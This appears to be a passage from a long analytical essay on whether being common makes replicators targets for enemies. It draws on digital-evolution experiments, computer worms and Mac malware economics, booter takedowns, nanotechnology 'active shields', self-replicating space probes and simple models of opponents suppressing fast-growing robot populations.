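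Timing could explain some of the failures. *When the novelty wears off* cites a meta-analysis in which the advantage lasted as little as 50 years. Enemies may follow the plant from its home range, and local ones may start attacking it. A common newcomer offers them more food and more chances to adapt. But in *The great escape*, Xirocostas, Ollerton and colleagues (2023) found that time, distance and climate did not explain patterns of enemy release. The 50-year figure is therefore a poor guide to how long a particular species will stay free of enemies.

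Enemies that multiply quickly can catch up much sooner. In Dhaka, phages overcame the cholera bacteria's new defence within a year, though too late to stop the epidemic. How many times a newcomer can double before an effective enemy arrives matters more than how many years pass.

### Which conditions matter most

The table shows when greater numbers are likely to increase or reduce an individual's risk. The conditions can have opposite effects, as when specialised weevils are slow to multiply, and the overall effect may change as a boom continues.

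| Condition | More numbers, more risk | More numbers, less risk |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Enemies depend on this type or search for it, as jays do when they form a search image | Enemies live mainly on other food, so their numbers hardly depend on this type |
| Speed of the enemy's response | Enemies breed or arrive during the boom, as some acorn weevils do | The boom ends first, as with cicadas, or the prey keep multiplying faster than the enemies can |
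| Saturation | Enemies can still kill many more | Each enemy is already killing as many as it can |
| Refuges | Hiding places are limited, so extra individuals are exposed | The group itself provides shelter, as a large bacterial colony does for cells in its interior |
| Evolved defence | The common type is easy to find or infect, or enemies have evolved a way around its defences | The type became common because it is well defended, as the best camouflaged moths did |

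## Have self-copying programs been attacked for being common?

People and other programs have attacked self-copying programs, sometimes for being common. The clearest cases are simulations in which parasites multiply while their hosts are plentiful and die back once hosts are scarce, much as phages do. On real computers, criminals tend to favour widely used systems, but they also consider how well a system is defended. When police closed the busiest websites that sell online attacks, the number of attacks fell but recovered within weeks.

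### Parasites in Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. Tom Ray, a biologist then at the University of Delaware, started it with one program of 80 instructions that did nothing but copy itself. Random errors altered some copies. Once the memory was about 80 per cent full, the system began deleting programs, starting with the oldest and those that had made the most errors. Programs therefore competed for space and processor time.

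Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. One kind began with a single error that made a program measure its own length as 45 instructions instead of 80. Its offspring lacked the copying code, so they could not reproduce alone. But programs in Tierra can run each other's code, and these parasites used the copying code of any suitable host nearby in memory. They harmed the host only by competing with it for space.

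In runs that favoured short programs, the parasites outcompeted their hosts and spread. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had none within reach. Their failed searches counted as errors, so the system deleted these parasites and the hosts recovered. The two populations rose and fell in Lotka-Volterra cycles.

Some hosts then evolved immunity. Ray tested 15 parasites, each 51 instructions long, against one immune host, and only one of them could live on it. The page *immunity* in Ray's illustrated account of Tierra shows immune hosts increasing after parasites have made ordinary hosts rare. Parasites generally evolved a way around the new defence after a while.

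Other hosts evolved code that made a parasite running it copy the host. These hosts drove the parasites extinct and took over, leaving a community of closely related programs. Some of their descendants could copy themselves only with help from similar neighbours, and cheats just 27 instructions long invaded by exploiting that cooperation.

Ray also tested whether parasites preserve diversity. He switched off mutation and started with hosts of 20 lengths and no parasites. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest remained. He repeated the run with one type of parasite, and 15 lengths of host remained after 35 million instructions.

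The difference is large, but Ray reports only one run of each kind. He also doesn't report which hosts the parasites used most, so the result supports the diversity claim but not the claims about growth or abundance. In simple steady-state models, one shared enemy cannot make 15 competitors coexist, so the populations were probably still rising and falling, or the parasites had only slowed the loss of competitors.

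### Did rare types do better in Avida?

Avida is a similar system, but its parasites do harm their hosts. In *Rapid Host-Parasite Coevolution Drives the Production and Maintenance of Diversity*, Zaman, Devangam and Ofria (2011) gave hosts a single resource and nine ways to take it up, each a different logic task. A parasite could infect a host only if they shared at least one task, and it then took 80 per cent of the host's processor time. The design imitates phages that enter bacteria through the proteins the bacteria use to feed. A host can escape by switching to a task its parasites don't perform, until they evolve to perform it too.

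The team ran 50 populations with parasites and 50 without. Parasites raised the hosts' diversity about as much as a sixfold increase in the number of equally common types would. When the team switched off mutation halfway through, the difference at the end was still about threefold, so parasites helped preserve existing types as well as favouring new ones. These figures leave out nine of the 50 populations with parasites, mostly because the parasites had died out.

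The infection rule probably gave rare types an advantage. If parasites evolve to match the most common task, a host that performs an unusual one is safer. Zaman's team, writing for the BEACON Center, compared this to a traffic jam, where the best detour is the one the fewest drivers take.

However, Zaman and colleagues offered two explanations, and the experiment did not separate them. The first is the abundance claim. The second is the trade-off between competition and defence from Thingstad's models, under which resistant hosts gain ground only while parasites are common.

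Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) ran the populations for longer in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*. The hardest task evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of those without, even though it brought hosts no more food than the easy tasks. Parasites often came to perform four or five tasks each, while most hosts performed only one. Returning to an abandoned task gave a host little protection, because many parasites could still perform it.

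So a new host was better protected than one that was merely rare. These parasites kept their old abilities, unlike the blue jays with their search images.

The team then let hosts evolve against parasites that could not adapt to them. In one test the mix of parasites stayed fixed, and in another it changed as it had in an earlier run. In both, hosts evolved to perform harder tasks than they did without parasites, but not as hard as when the parasites could adapt.

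### Programs that fight each other

Programs can also become more alike when each new one is selected for how well it does against past opponents. In Core War, a 1984 game, programs share a simulated memory and win by making the others crash. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write and modify these programs over many rounds. Each round, the researchers kept the program that did best against the winners of all earlier rounds.

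Programs evolved against a single opponent were specialists. Together they beat or drew with 96 per cent of 294 programs written by people, but on average each one did so against only 28 per cent. Programs evolved against a growing list of past winners did better against unfamiliar opponents. Those from separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code remained just as varied. This convergence was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs.

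There were also 77 per cent fewer rock-paper-scissors relationships, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, when each new program faced up to ten past winners instead of only the latest. Unlike a bacterium with its own specialised phage, each program had to do well against every past winner at once, which favoured a general-purpose strategy.

The experiment is weak evidence on whether being common is dangerous, because each past winner entered a battle only once, however successful it had been. Within a battle, the best programs tended to split into many processes, which helped because an opponent has to stop all of them to win.

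### Worms that removed other worms

Programs that hunt other programs are almost as old as computer networks. In the early 1970s Bob Thomas, an engineer at the American company Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote Creeper, which moved between computers on the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, and displayed a teasing message. His colleague Ray Tomlinson made a version that copied itself, then wrote Reaper to find and delete it. Reaper's task was easy because the network was small and Creeper did not evolve. Creeper was Reaper's only target, so Tomlinson did not choose it for being more common than other programs.

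A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. In August 2003 the Blaster worm infected huge numbers of Windows computers. Within about a week, somebody released a second worm, Welchia, which removed Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch for the flaw Blaster had exploited.

Welchia cleaned and repaired some computers, but its search for other computers flooded networks with traffic. It disrupted check-in at Air Canada and slowed the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. Its author had set it to delete itself in 2004.

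Welchia was closer to a competitor than to a predator. Unlike a phage, which needs its host to reproduce, Welchia could infect a vulnerable computer whether or not Blaster was there. Removing Blaster therefore did nothing to limit Welchia, and a worm of this kind can become a bigger problem than the one it removes.

Worm writers have also attacked common rival worms. In 2004, some versions of the Netsky worm removed Mydoom and Bagle, two of the most widespread worms of the time. Netsky then became one of the most common worms, so computer owners gained little.

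### The argument over software monocultures

A few weeks after Blaster appeared, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that Microsoft's dominance made computing less safe. *The Cost of Principle* (2003) quotes their call to "break the monoculture". In *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer says he thinks the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to use the term "monoculture", in 1997. Geer lost his job at a security consultancy after the report came out, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

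A software monoculture raises two separate concerns. A single flaw can affect every computer that shares it, much as one phage can ruin a vat of uniform cheese starter. Attackers may also deliberately target the most common system.

The first danger exists even when no one chooses the targets. Suppose a worm contacts computers at random, and each infected computer makes ten attempts before its owner cleans it. If 96 per cent of computers are vulnerable, each infection leads to almost ten more. If only 4 per cent are vulnerable, each leads to 0.4 on average, and the outbreak dies out. To keep spreading, this worm needs at least one computer in ten to be vulnerable, just as a phage needs a minimum density of hosts.

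A faster worm needs far fewer vulnerable computers to spread. Rarity gave almost no protection against the Witty worm, which in March 2004 infected about 12,000 computers, or most of those running vulnerable versions of one company's security products, in under an hour.

CIO Insight reports that in 2006 Microsoft announced "code-scrambling diversity" for Windows Vista. This varied where parts of a program sat in memory from one computer to the next, so an attack that worked on one could fail on another. One attack may therefore reach fewer computers than a system's market share suggests, just as one phage can infect only some of the cells in a bacterial species.

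It was harder to test whether attackers choose the most common system. For years there was very little malicious software (malware) for Apple's Mac computers. MIT Technology Review (2004) gave two reasons, better security and too few users to interest hackers, and considered the second more important. Gruber (2008) thought technical differences mattered too, and asked whether malware would struggle to spread on any system or affect all of them if three systems held 40, 40 and 20 per cent of the market.

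### When does a rarer system become worth attacking?

O'Donnell (2008), in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, used game theory to estimate when criminals would turn to the Mac. As MacSurfer summarises the model, other computers run antivirus software that stops a fraction d of attacks, while Macs have none. Every infected computer is worth the same amount, v. If the Mac's market share is m, attacking other computers brings in (1 − d)(1 − m)v and attacking Macs brings in mv. The two are equal when

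m = (1 − d) / (2 − d)

If antivirus software stops 80 per cent of attacks on the more common system, criminals switch to the rarer one once its market share passes a threshold of 0.2/1.2, or about 17 per cent. Without antivirus software, the threshold would be 50 per cent, and criminals would attack whichever system was more common. If the software stops 90 per cent of attacks, the threshold falls to 9 per cent, so better protection for the common system makes the rarer one a target at a smaller market share.

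Large-scale attacks on Macs came earlier than the model predicted. In 2012 a program called Flashback infected more than 650,000 Macs, according to The Conversation. Sparrowvsrevolution writes in *Game Theory, Antivirus Improvements Explain Rise In Mac Malware* that Macs had only 11 per cent of the market at the time. The same article reports O'Donnell's explanation that antivirus software on Windows may have been better than he had assumed.

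The formula gives 11 per cent if the software stopped about 88 per cent of attacks. It gives the same threshold if the software stopped only 80 per cent and an infected Mac was worth about 1.6 times as much as another computer, so the model cannot show which explanation is right. A critic in SecurityBrief UK called the model's original figure arbitrary, but agreed that criminals would find Macs more worthwhile as more people used them.

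The model also leaves out the effort of changing targets. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* explains that criminals could buy ready-made malware for Windows but had to build their own tools to attack Macs. So a system that has been common for years may keep attracting most attacks even after a rival becomes an equally profitable target.

Later figures suggest that users of the most common operating system do not always face the highest risk. In 2019 the security company Malwarebytes detected about 11 threats per Mac and about six per Windows computer among its customers. Most of the Mac threats were adware and other unwanted programs, which are usually less harmful than the worst Windows malware. Malwarebytes customers may also not be typical of all users.

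A worm has to build up its numbers on vulnerable computers, and it declines when they become scarce. Criminals who choose targets for profit can instead ignore a system while its market share is small, then attack it with money and skills they gained elsewhere. The risk to each computer running the system could therefore rise suddenly after only a small increase in market share.

Profits reduce this difference, because criminals can use the money from one attack to fund the next. They may also want an infected computer to keep running if it earns them money, much as a temperate phage benefits from a living host.

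### What happened when police closed the biggest attack services

Police usually earn nothing from the criminal services they close, so their capacity does not automatically grow with the number of targets. Their campaigns against booters, websites where customers pay a few dollars to flood someone's internet connection with traffic, show what can happen when an opponent deliberately removes the leading services. Booters do not copy themselves, but their operators can quickly rebuild them.

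In December 2022 the FBI used researchers' data to find the busiest booters. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Evidence based policing (of booters)* reports that 17 of the top 20 went offline on a single day. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Aftermath* that 25 of the 48 seized services returned, half of them within 19 hours. The returning sites had 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than before.

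Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 per cent for about six weeks at most, and part of the drop may have been a normal Christmas lull. In May 2023 police seized 11 services, nine of them for the second time. All 11 came back, and the number of attacks hardly changed.

An earlier campaign in 2018 also had only a brief effect. *DDoS Hide & Seek* found a temporary reduction in attack traffic and one booter that quickly returned under a new address. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) also studied the campaign in *Booting the Booters*. Activity took about six weeks to recover, according to a post on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper. In 2022 the post's author expected the new disruption to last longer, because police now had prompt evidence of what was working, but it did not.

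After the 2018 campaign, large surviving booters took over the seized services' customers. After the 2022 seizures, small new booters drove the recovery, and none gained a large share. The 2022 recovery looks like a weak form of kill the winner, in which removing leaders makes room for newcomers while demand sets the total number of attacks, much as the nutrient supply sets the total population in a chemostat. But according to Vu and colleagues, two large booters with more than half of all reported attacks survived both waves.

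The seizures did persuade some operators to quit. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* describes operators who offered their code for sale or looked for freelance work. Police also set up fake booters that warned customers who registered, which made people less willing to trust the real ones. Unlike phages, police can deter operators and customers they never arrest.

Discouraging customers may be cheaper than closing services. From December 2017 to June 2018, British police spent a few thousand pounds on search adverts warning that these attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped rising for about six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the adverts ended.

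## Could predator machines hold down self-replicating machines?

Predator machines could probably hold down self-replicating machines, but only under narrow conditions. Fast-multiplying machines may outgrow a fixed number of predators. Predators that copy themselves might keep up, but if they can copy themselves without consuming other machines, they become a runaway population too. These conclusions rest on engineering estimates and mathematical models, because nobody has built physical machines that survive and multiply in the wild.

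### Drexler's active shields

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described assemblers, molecular machines that could build almost anything from common materials, including copies of themselves. He warned that a tough, fast-spreading kind could reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Nanotechnologists call this the grey goo problem.

Drexler proposed an active shield, an automated defence made of tiny machines that would fight dangerous replicators somewhat the way white blood cells fight germs. He thought walls were too brittle because a single breach could be disastrous.

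Drexler thought a shield could work mainly because similar defences already exist in nature. Cells destroy viruses and immune systems destroy bacteria, and both have the advantages of fighting on home ground, such as stockpiled resources. But he expected dangerous replicators to be far simpler to design than a defence against them, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. Developers would therefore have to keep assemblers in sealed laboratories while they tested trial shields against trial replicators. Drexler hoped that automated engineering could fit a million years of design work into one year, which would leave any attacker far behind.

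Immune systems show that molecular machinery can fight replicators. They are weaker evidence that a new defence would work in time, because evolution improved them over perhaps a billion years while infections killed countless hosts. Nobody could improve a shield for the whole biosphere through repeated failures of that kind.

### Waste heat and warning time

The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how much warning defenders might have. The smallest plausible machine that could feed on living things would contain about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed them, the descendants of one machine would consume the biosphere in two to three hours. The wind would take about a month to carry them around the world, but an attacker could avoid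 that delay by releasing machines in many places at once.

Heat is harder to avoid. Freitas assumes that the machines give off about 100 megajoules of waste heat for every kilogram of new machine they build. Call this figure E. If a population has a total mass M and each machine takes a time τ to copy itself, the population releases heat at the rate

P = EM/τ

Machines that copy themselves in 100 seconds give off a megawatt of heat per kilogram. A population of 50 million tonnes, about 0.001 per cent of the mass of all living things, would raise Earth's average surface temperature to about 27 °C. To avoid heating the planet further, the machines would then have to take twice as long to copy themselves each time their mass doubled. The remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months.

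A stealthier population could limit the warming to about 4 °C, which Freitas thought was close to what climate monitoring would notice at once. He says this would take about 20 months, but by the paper's equations the last doubling alone takes that long, so the machines would spend about three years growing at the slower, heat-limited pace.

Machines that replicate even more slowly might not give off enough heat to be detected, but defenders would have many years to find them by sampling soil, water and air. New growth might also replace what the machines consumed. Freitas estimates that the machines would have to consume between 0.4 and 10 per cent of all living matter a year to outpace this growth.

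These figures apply to machines that have to stay cool. Machines built only to destroy could keep heating the planet until water boiled, and their last doubling would then take about two weeks. Almost everything would be dead before water boiled, so the heat limit slows the machines but might not save what they eat. The result also depends heavily on the figure of 100 megajoules. Drexler thought a thousandth of that might be physically possible, and the last doubling could then take about 17 minutes without boiling water. Freitas knew of no design that efficient.

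The same formula shows why fast replicators are easier to find. A population becomes detectable when its mass reaches Pτ/E, where P is now the smallest amount of extra heat that instruments can detect. Freitas puts P at about 2 trillion watts worldwide for machines on the seabed. The table shows how much time defenders would have after detection if the population doubled with every round of copying until it reached 20 trillion tonnes, roughly the mass of carbon in seabed methane.

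| Time to make a copy | Mass when detectable | Time left after detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 2,000 tonnes | 55 minutes |
| 1,000 seconds | 20,000 tonnes | 8 hours |
| 100,000 seconds (28 hours) | 2 million tonnes | 27 days |

Defenders who look for heat would find the fastest-growing machines while they were still few, which is a little like the growth claim in kill the winner. But they would also have the least time to stop them. In practice the machines' own heat would slow their growth before they reached the final mass, and most of the warning time in Freitas's argument comes from that slowdown rather than from early detection.

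Machines that floated in the air and ran on sunlight would be harder to detect by their heat, because most of that sunlight would have turned into heat anyway. Freitas calculates, ignoring the time the machines need to spread, that such "grey dust", built from atmospheric gases, could block out the sun two days after the first machine began copying itself. Existing instruments could detect a 1 per cent loss of sunlight, but only three and a half hours before the sun was blocked out. Freitas suggests that better dust monitors might detect the machines at less than a hundred-millionth of their final mass, which would extend the warning to at least 14 hours.

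### Must the defenders copy themselves?

Freitas prefers defenders that cannot copy themselves. Factories would make them in advance and store them around the world. Against grey dust, each of a million sites would launch 88 kilograms of tiny robots carrying a net of very fine fibres. Together the nets would cover the planet and filter the whole atmosphere in about a day.

That is too slow to keep the sky from going dark. Freitas expects the defenders to catch up afterwards, because the dust would shade itself and stop growing exponentially. But the margin looks thin. By his figures, the dust would still produce about 30 times its own mass a day, roughly as much as the nets could hold. Ten thousand times as much netting could filter the air in about 15 minutes, but it would weigh around 44 million tonnes.

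If a replicator takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself and a defender takes 10 seconds to find and disable one, each defender can destroy 100 replicators in the time one replicator takes to copy itself. One defender per 100 replicators would then be enough to keep the number of replicators level. Freitas expects destruction to be much quicker than copying, because breaking a complex machine usually takes fewer resources than building one.

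But a fixed stock of a million defenders could hold at most 100 million of these replicators, and any larger population would outgrow them. This is the escape threshold described earlier for animals whose predators can eat only so much. If the replicators copied themselves in 100 seconds instead, they would escape at 10 million, so here too fast growers escape more easily. Defenders would also take longer to find each replicator when few were left, so the last ones would be the hardest to remove.

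An attacker could exploit this by spreading machines widely and letting them multiply in secret before they did any harm. To catch them early, Freitas imagines about 10²¹ microscopic monitors that check every cell in every plant and animal about once a year. The monitors would take up only about 1,000 cubic metres and use 10 gigawatts, around 0.1 per cent of the power people generated at the time. These figures don't show that the monitors could recognise a well-disguised machine.

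The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2006) describes debating with Freitas whether such a defence could work without self-replication. In Freitas's plan, people would detect the attackers, quickly design a countermeasure and manufacture it in large numbers. Kurzweil thinks this would work at first but fail once the attackers became more intelligent. He points out that the biological immune system evolved to replicate.

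Kurzweil's argument combines adaptation with self-replication, which engineers could separate. Defenders have to change as attackers change, but engineers can redesign them and build the new versions in a factory, without making any of them able to copy itself. Speed is a stronger reason to make defenders self-replicate. A factory that makes a fixed number of defenders a day will eventually fall behind an exponentially growing population of attackers, unless the factory grows too or something else stops the attackers.

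### Is the shield itself too dangerous?

In his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) warned that new technologies, including nanotechnology, threatened to make humans an endangered species. Joy did not think a shield was the answer, and Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, quotes his objection that it seemed "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it". According to Kurzweil, Joy was concerned that this immune system could turn on us.

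The concern is reasonable because a shield would have to operate almost everywhere, act faster than people could supervise it and destroy whatever it identified as a threat. Freitas's monitors would enter living cells, where they could damage something harmless if they misidentified it as an attacker.

Kurzweil replies that the immune system can attack the body, as it does in autoimmune diseases, but people would not live long without it. Freitas argues that a ban on all molecular manufacturing would fail, and would mostly slow responsible groups that might develop defences. He would instead ban only the most dangerous systems, such as replicators that forage on their own, and keep defences ready in case somebody broke the ban. By 2003 Joy also wanted to give "the good guys a head start".

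These replies make a good case for having some defence, but they do not show that a shield would be safe. An autoimmune disease harms one person, while a fault in a worldwide shield could harm everyone at once. Joy's objection is strongest against defenders that copy themselves. If defenders cannot copy themselves, the number people have built limits the damage they can do.

The shield may also be less necessary than Drexler first thought. Freitas quotes a 2004 paper in which Chris Phoenix and Drexler argue that molecular factories do not need free-roaming replicators. Such machines would be very hard to build and of little use to most people, and Phoenix and Drexler consider other weapons a more serious danger. That makes an accident much less likely, but it would not stop someone who wanted to build replicators for an attack.

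### Probes that eat other probes

Astronomers have discussed predator machines for a different reason. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that a single civilisation could fill the galaxy with self-replicating probes. Estimates of the time needed range from about 4 million to 300 million years, a small fraction of the galaxy's age. Yet we have seen no probes, which Tipler took as evidence that no such civilisation exists.

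Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that a sensible civilisation would never build self-replicating probes, because a copying error might produce probes that attacked their makers or turned all the matter in the galaxy into more probes. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, doubts that every civilisation would hold back, because a few individuals could ignore a ban.

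In *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, Wiley (2011) also thinks that engineers could make dangerous errors extremely rare. Visiting every star would take about 100 billion copies. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get a malignant cancer. Cells avoid becoming cancerous partly by repairing their DNA and destroying themselves when repair fails, so the comparison assumes that probes would have safeguards at least as good.

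Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested in 2005 that self-replicating probes might limit their own numbers, because some would mutate into predators and use other probes as raw material. Forgan considers this plausible because taking apart another probe would probably be the most energy-efficient way for a probe to copy itself.

Wiley argues that predators would appear too late to stop the expansion. Probes could hardly catch one another between stars, so predators would have to attack while their prey stopped to make copies. But the predators would also have to stop to copy themselves. If both travelled at the same speed, a predator that appeared on the eastern side of the expansion could not catch the probes heading west before they reached the edge of the galaxy.

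Predators could still keep the original probes out of the region beyond them, which Wiley calls a "predator shadow". If predators arose independently on all sides, they could surround the expansion. Wiley thinks this would require an implausibly high mutation rate, and several civilisations could together fill the galaxy even if predators confined each one.

This argument works well for how far the first probes would get, but less well for how many would survive. Wiley accepts that in a finite galaxy, perfectly effective predators would eventually wipe out defenceless prey. Predators that saved time by dismantling other probes might also catch up in one direction, though not in every direction at once.

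Forgan modelled what happens after both predator and prey probes have spread. The simulation places 500 stars in the part of the galaxy considered most suitable for life and links them in a network. Around each star, the two populations follow Lotka–Volterra equations like those used for phages and bacteria, with a limit on the number of prey. Some probes of each kind travel to neighbouring stars.

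In the basic version, the populations rose and fell for a time, then settled. When prey grew at different rates around different stars, the total kept fluctuating. Prey survived in large numbers throughout, so Forgan concludes that predators cannot explain why we see no probes.

The predators still suppressed the prey strongly. In the basic version, each star could support 20,000 prey. Ignoring travel between stars, Forgan's equations settle at about 1,000 prey and 430 predators per star, for a total of 7 per cent as many probes as there would be without predators. Predation on this scale is a poor explanation for an apparently empty galaxy, because half a million prey would remain around the 500 stars. But as in the phage model, faster growth would not make the prey more common.

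### When predators can live without prey

Forgan's predators die out without prey. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, consider this unrealistic because a probe's main purpose is to copy itself from raw materials, and a mutation that made it attack other probes would probably not remove that ability. They therefore added a term that lets predators multiply without prey.

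Let x be the number of prey and y the number of predators. Leaving out a small term for prey that mutate into predators, the equations are

dx/dt = (α − βy)x

dy/dt = (δx + A − γ)y

Suppose there are x prey and y predators. Prey multiply at rate α, and β measures how readily each predator kills them. Predators multiply at rate δx by eating prey and at rate A by using raw materials, and they break down at rate γ. If A is smaller than γ, the populations balance at x = (γ − A)/δ and y = α/β. If A is larger than γ, predators increase even when no prey are left, so no such balance exists.

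The table varies only A and takes the other rates from Chen and colleagues (α = 1, β = 0.5, γ = 0.2 and δ = 0.1). The units are arbitrary, and real populations could swing around these levels.

| Predators' growth on raw materials (A) | Prey | Predators | All machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.19 | 0.1 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | Grow without limit | Grow without limit |

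In Chen and colleagues' simulation with A at 0.95, the prey soon disappeared and the predators took their place, growing exponentially and, in the long run, about as fast as the original probes would have grown without them. In a finite environment the predators would stop growing in number when they ran short of materials, but so would the original probes.

Predators that copy themselves limit the total number of machines only if they depend on their prey. Phages do, but the Welchia worm could spread without its prey, the Blaster worm.

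The table also shows that predators need not depend entirely on their prey. Those that get some of what they need from raw materials can survive on fewer prey and so keep prey rarer. The most effective predator can almost support itself on raw materials alone, but a small improvement would then let it survive without prey.

If predators can evolve, natural selection would favour those that make better use of raw materials, because they leave more copies. Engineers could make this less likely by leaving out the equipment for processing raw materials, so that a predator would need many changes at once to become independent of its prey. Chen and colleagues say that a single fault might also produce predators that could live only on other probes, if one system controlled both how a probe found materials and how it recognised its own kind. They advise designers who want their probes to spread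 to keep these two functions separate. Designers who wanted to limit the probes might combine them.

Predators that depend on prey decline once prey become rare, so a few prey may survive and multiply again. A shield that relied on such predators might turn one large outbreak into a series of smaller ones. To remove every dangerous machine, it would also need defenders that could keep searching when almost none were left.

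Defenders could instead need people's help to copy themselves. In a design called broadcast architecture, a machine has to receive some of the instructions for copying itself from a central source. Operators could let defenders multiply during an outbreak and stop transmitting when it ended. Kurzweil thinks this would make nanotechnology safer, but warns that a determined person could find ways around it.

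## Would a fast-growing machine population become a target for opponents?

A fast-growing machine population would probably become a target if a state or company saw it as a threat. Opponents would do better to act early, and to aim at the factories, data centres and power supplies behind the growth rather than at individual machines. A large population scattered over many countries would be much harder to suppress. Machines that earn money for powerful people may never face a serious attack.

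### How opponents differ from phages

Phages become numerous only after their host does, but people can act on what they expect to happen. They might attack ten machines because they expect a million, or tolerate a million if they expect no harm from them. Fast growth therefore puts machines at risk only if somebody notices it and thinks the growth will do damage.

Opponents also have budgets, and destroying machines does not add to them. Phages multiply by killing bacteria, but an army that fires a missile at a factory has one missile fewer. A frightened government may buy more missiles as the machines multiply, which would resemble a predator's numerical response, where predators become more numerous as their prey does. But the government could also buy missiles before the machines multiply, or decide not to buy any.

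Like the criminals who choose between Windows and Mac computers, opponents weigh what they would gain from an attack against what it would cost. Suppose a government believes that a population of machines will cause it a loss L with probability p. A successful attack would cost K, including any retaliation, and would end whatever benefit B the government gets from the machines. Attacking is worthwhile if

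pL > K + B

Suppose p is 2 per cent and L is 1,000, so pL is 20. If K is 12 and B is 3, the attack is worthwhile because pL exceeds their sum of 15. It stops being worthwhile if the machines bring the government a benefit of 10 instead of 3, which raises the sum to 22. Growth can raise all four quantities, so a population that doubles may become either a more or a less attractive target.

### How many machines could opponents hold down?

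Suppose opponents destroy C machines a day, and a population of N machines grows at a rate r when nobody attacks it. The population then changes at the rate

dN/dt = rN − C

The population therefore outgrows its opponents once it exceeds C/r, the escape threshold. Unlike the predators described earlier, these opponents destroy the same number of machines a day even when few are left.

If opponents destroy 100 machines a day and the population doubles every 30 days, the growth rate r is about 0.023 per day and the threshold is about 4,300 machines. The table adds two slower-growing populations and shows how long the descendants of one machine would take to reach the threshold if opponents destroyed none.

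| Doubling time | Escape threshold | Time to reach it from one machine |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 4,300 machines | 1 year |
| 1 year | 53,000 machines | 16 years |
| 6 years | 316,000 machines | 110 years |

Faster growth lowers the threshold, as it did for prey animals, and shortens the time opponents have to respond. Near the threshold, a small difference in starting size can determine whether the population survives. With a doubling time of 30 days, a population of 4,000 would be gone in about 16 weeks, while one of 5,000 would pass three million within a year.

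If opponents start by destroying C machines a day and their capacity also grows, at a rate g, the threshold becomes C/(r − g). If the machines double every 30 days and the opponents' capacity doubles every 60, the threshold is about 8,700 machines. If g is at least as large as r, there is no threshold, and opponents eventually destroy any population.

Opponents whose capacity grows only as fast as the machine population can eventually eliminate it, but this can happen far too late unless they start early. Suppose both double every 30 days. A population of 10,000 machines would rise to about 16,000 in eight weeks and disappear after 100 days. A population of 100,000 would last 1,000 days and, by the equations, peak at about 17 trillion.

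A single large attack mostly delays growth. Destroying 90 per cent of the machines sets the population back by 3.3 doublings, which is 100 days if it doubles every 30 days and more than three years if it doubles every year.

The model leaves out repairs, defences, shortages of materials and the difficulty of finding the last few machines. It also assumes that opponents have to destroy machines one at a time. Suppose the machines occupy sites of 10,000 each and opponents destroy one site a week, or about 1,400 machines a day on average. The threshold for 30-day doublings then rises to about 62,000 machines, or six sites. With only 100 machines per site, the threshold is about 620 machines, which is again six sites. So if opponents attack whole sites, the outcome would depend on how quickly new sites appear and, with so few sites, also on luck.

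### How fast could robots build robots?

Nobody has yet built robots that can make more robots without human help, so estimates of their growth start from existing factories. In a rough research note, *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect that individual robots probably could not copy themselves. They expect a network of factories to produce new robots together, with some making parts for the machines that make other machines.

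They estimate the first doubling time in two ways. In a year, American manufacturers produce goods worth about half as much as their buildings and equipment. If all of that output went into more factories, the stock would double in about two years, and good management by AI could shorten this to a year or less. The second estimate starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. The need to build new factories quickly raises the doubling time to about a year. In one passage they put the first doubling time at "a few years", whereas the number of robots in the world took six years to double most recently.

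Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubles. They use animals as a guide to how fast complex machines might one day multiply. Rat populations can double in about six weeks, and fruit fly populations in days. In the model above, each doubling of the growth rate halves the escape threshold, so opponents with a fixed capacity could lose control of a population they had been containing.

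Siemens' *Robotics & Embodied AI* quotes an industry count of 4,664,000 industrial robots in use worldwide, 9 per cent more than a year before. If robots like these could reproduce fast enough to double their number in a year, opponents would have to destroy about 8,900 a day to stop the increase.

A sensible opponent would target the factories rather than individual machines, because the population's growth would depend on them. A new factory usually takes a year or two to build, needs a great deal of power and is hard to hide. The first few doublings would probably be the slowest, giving opponents the most time to act.

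### Striking before a rival pulls ahead

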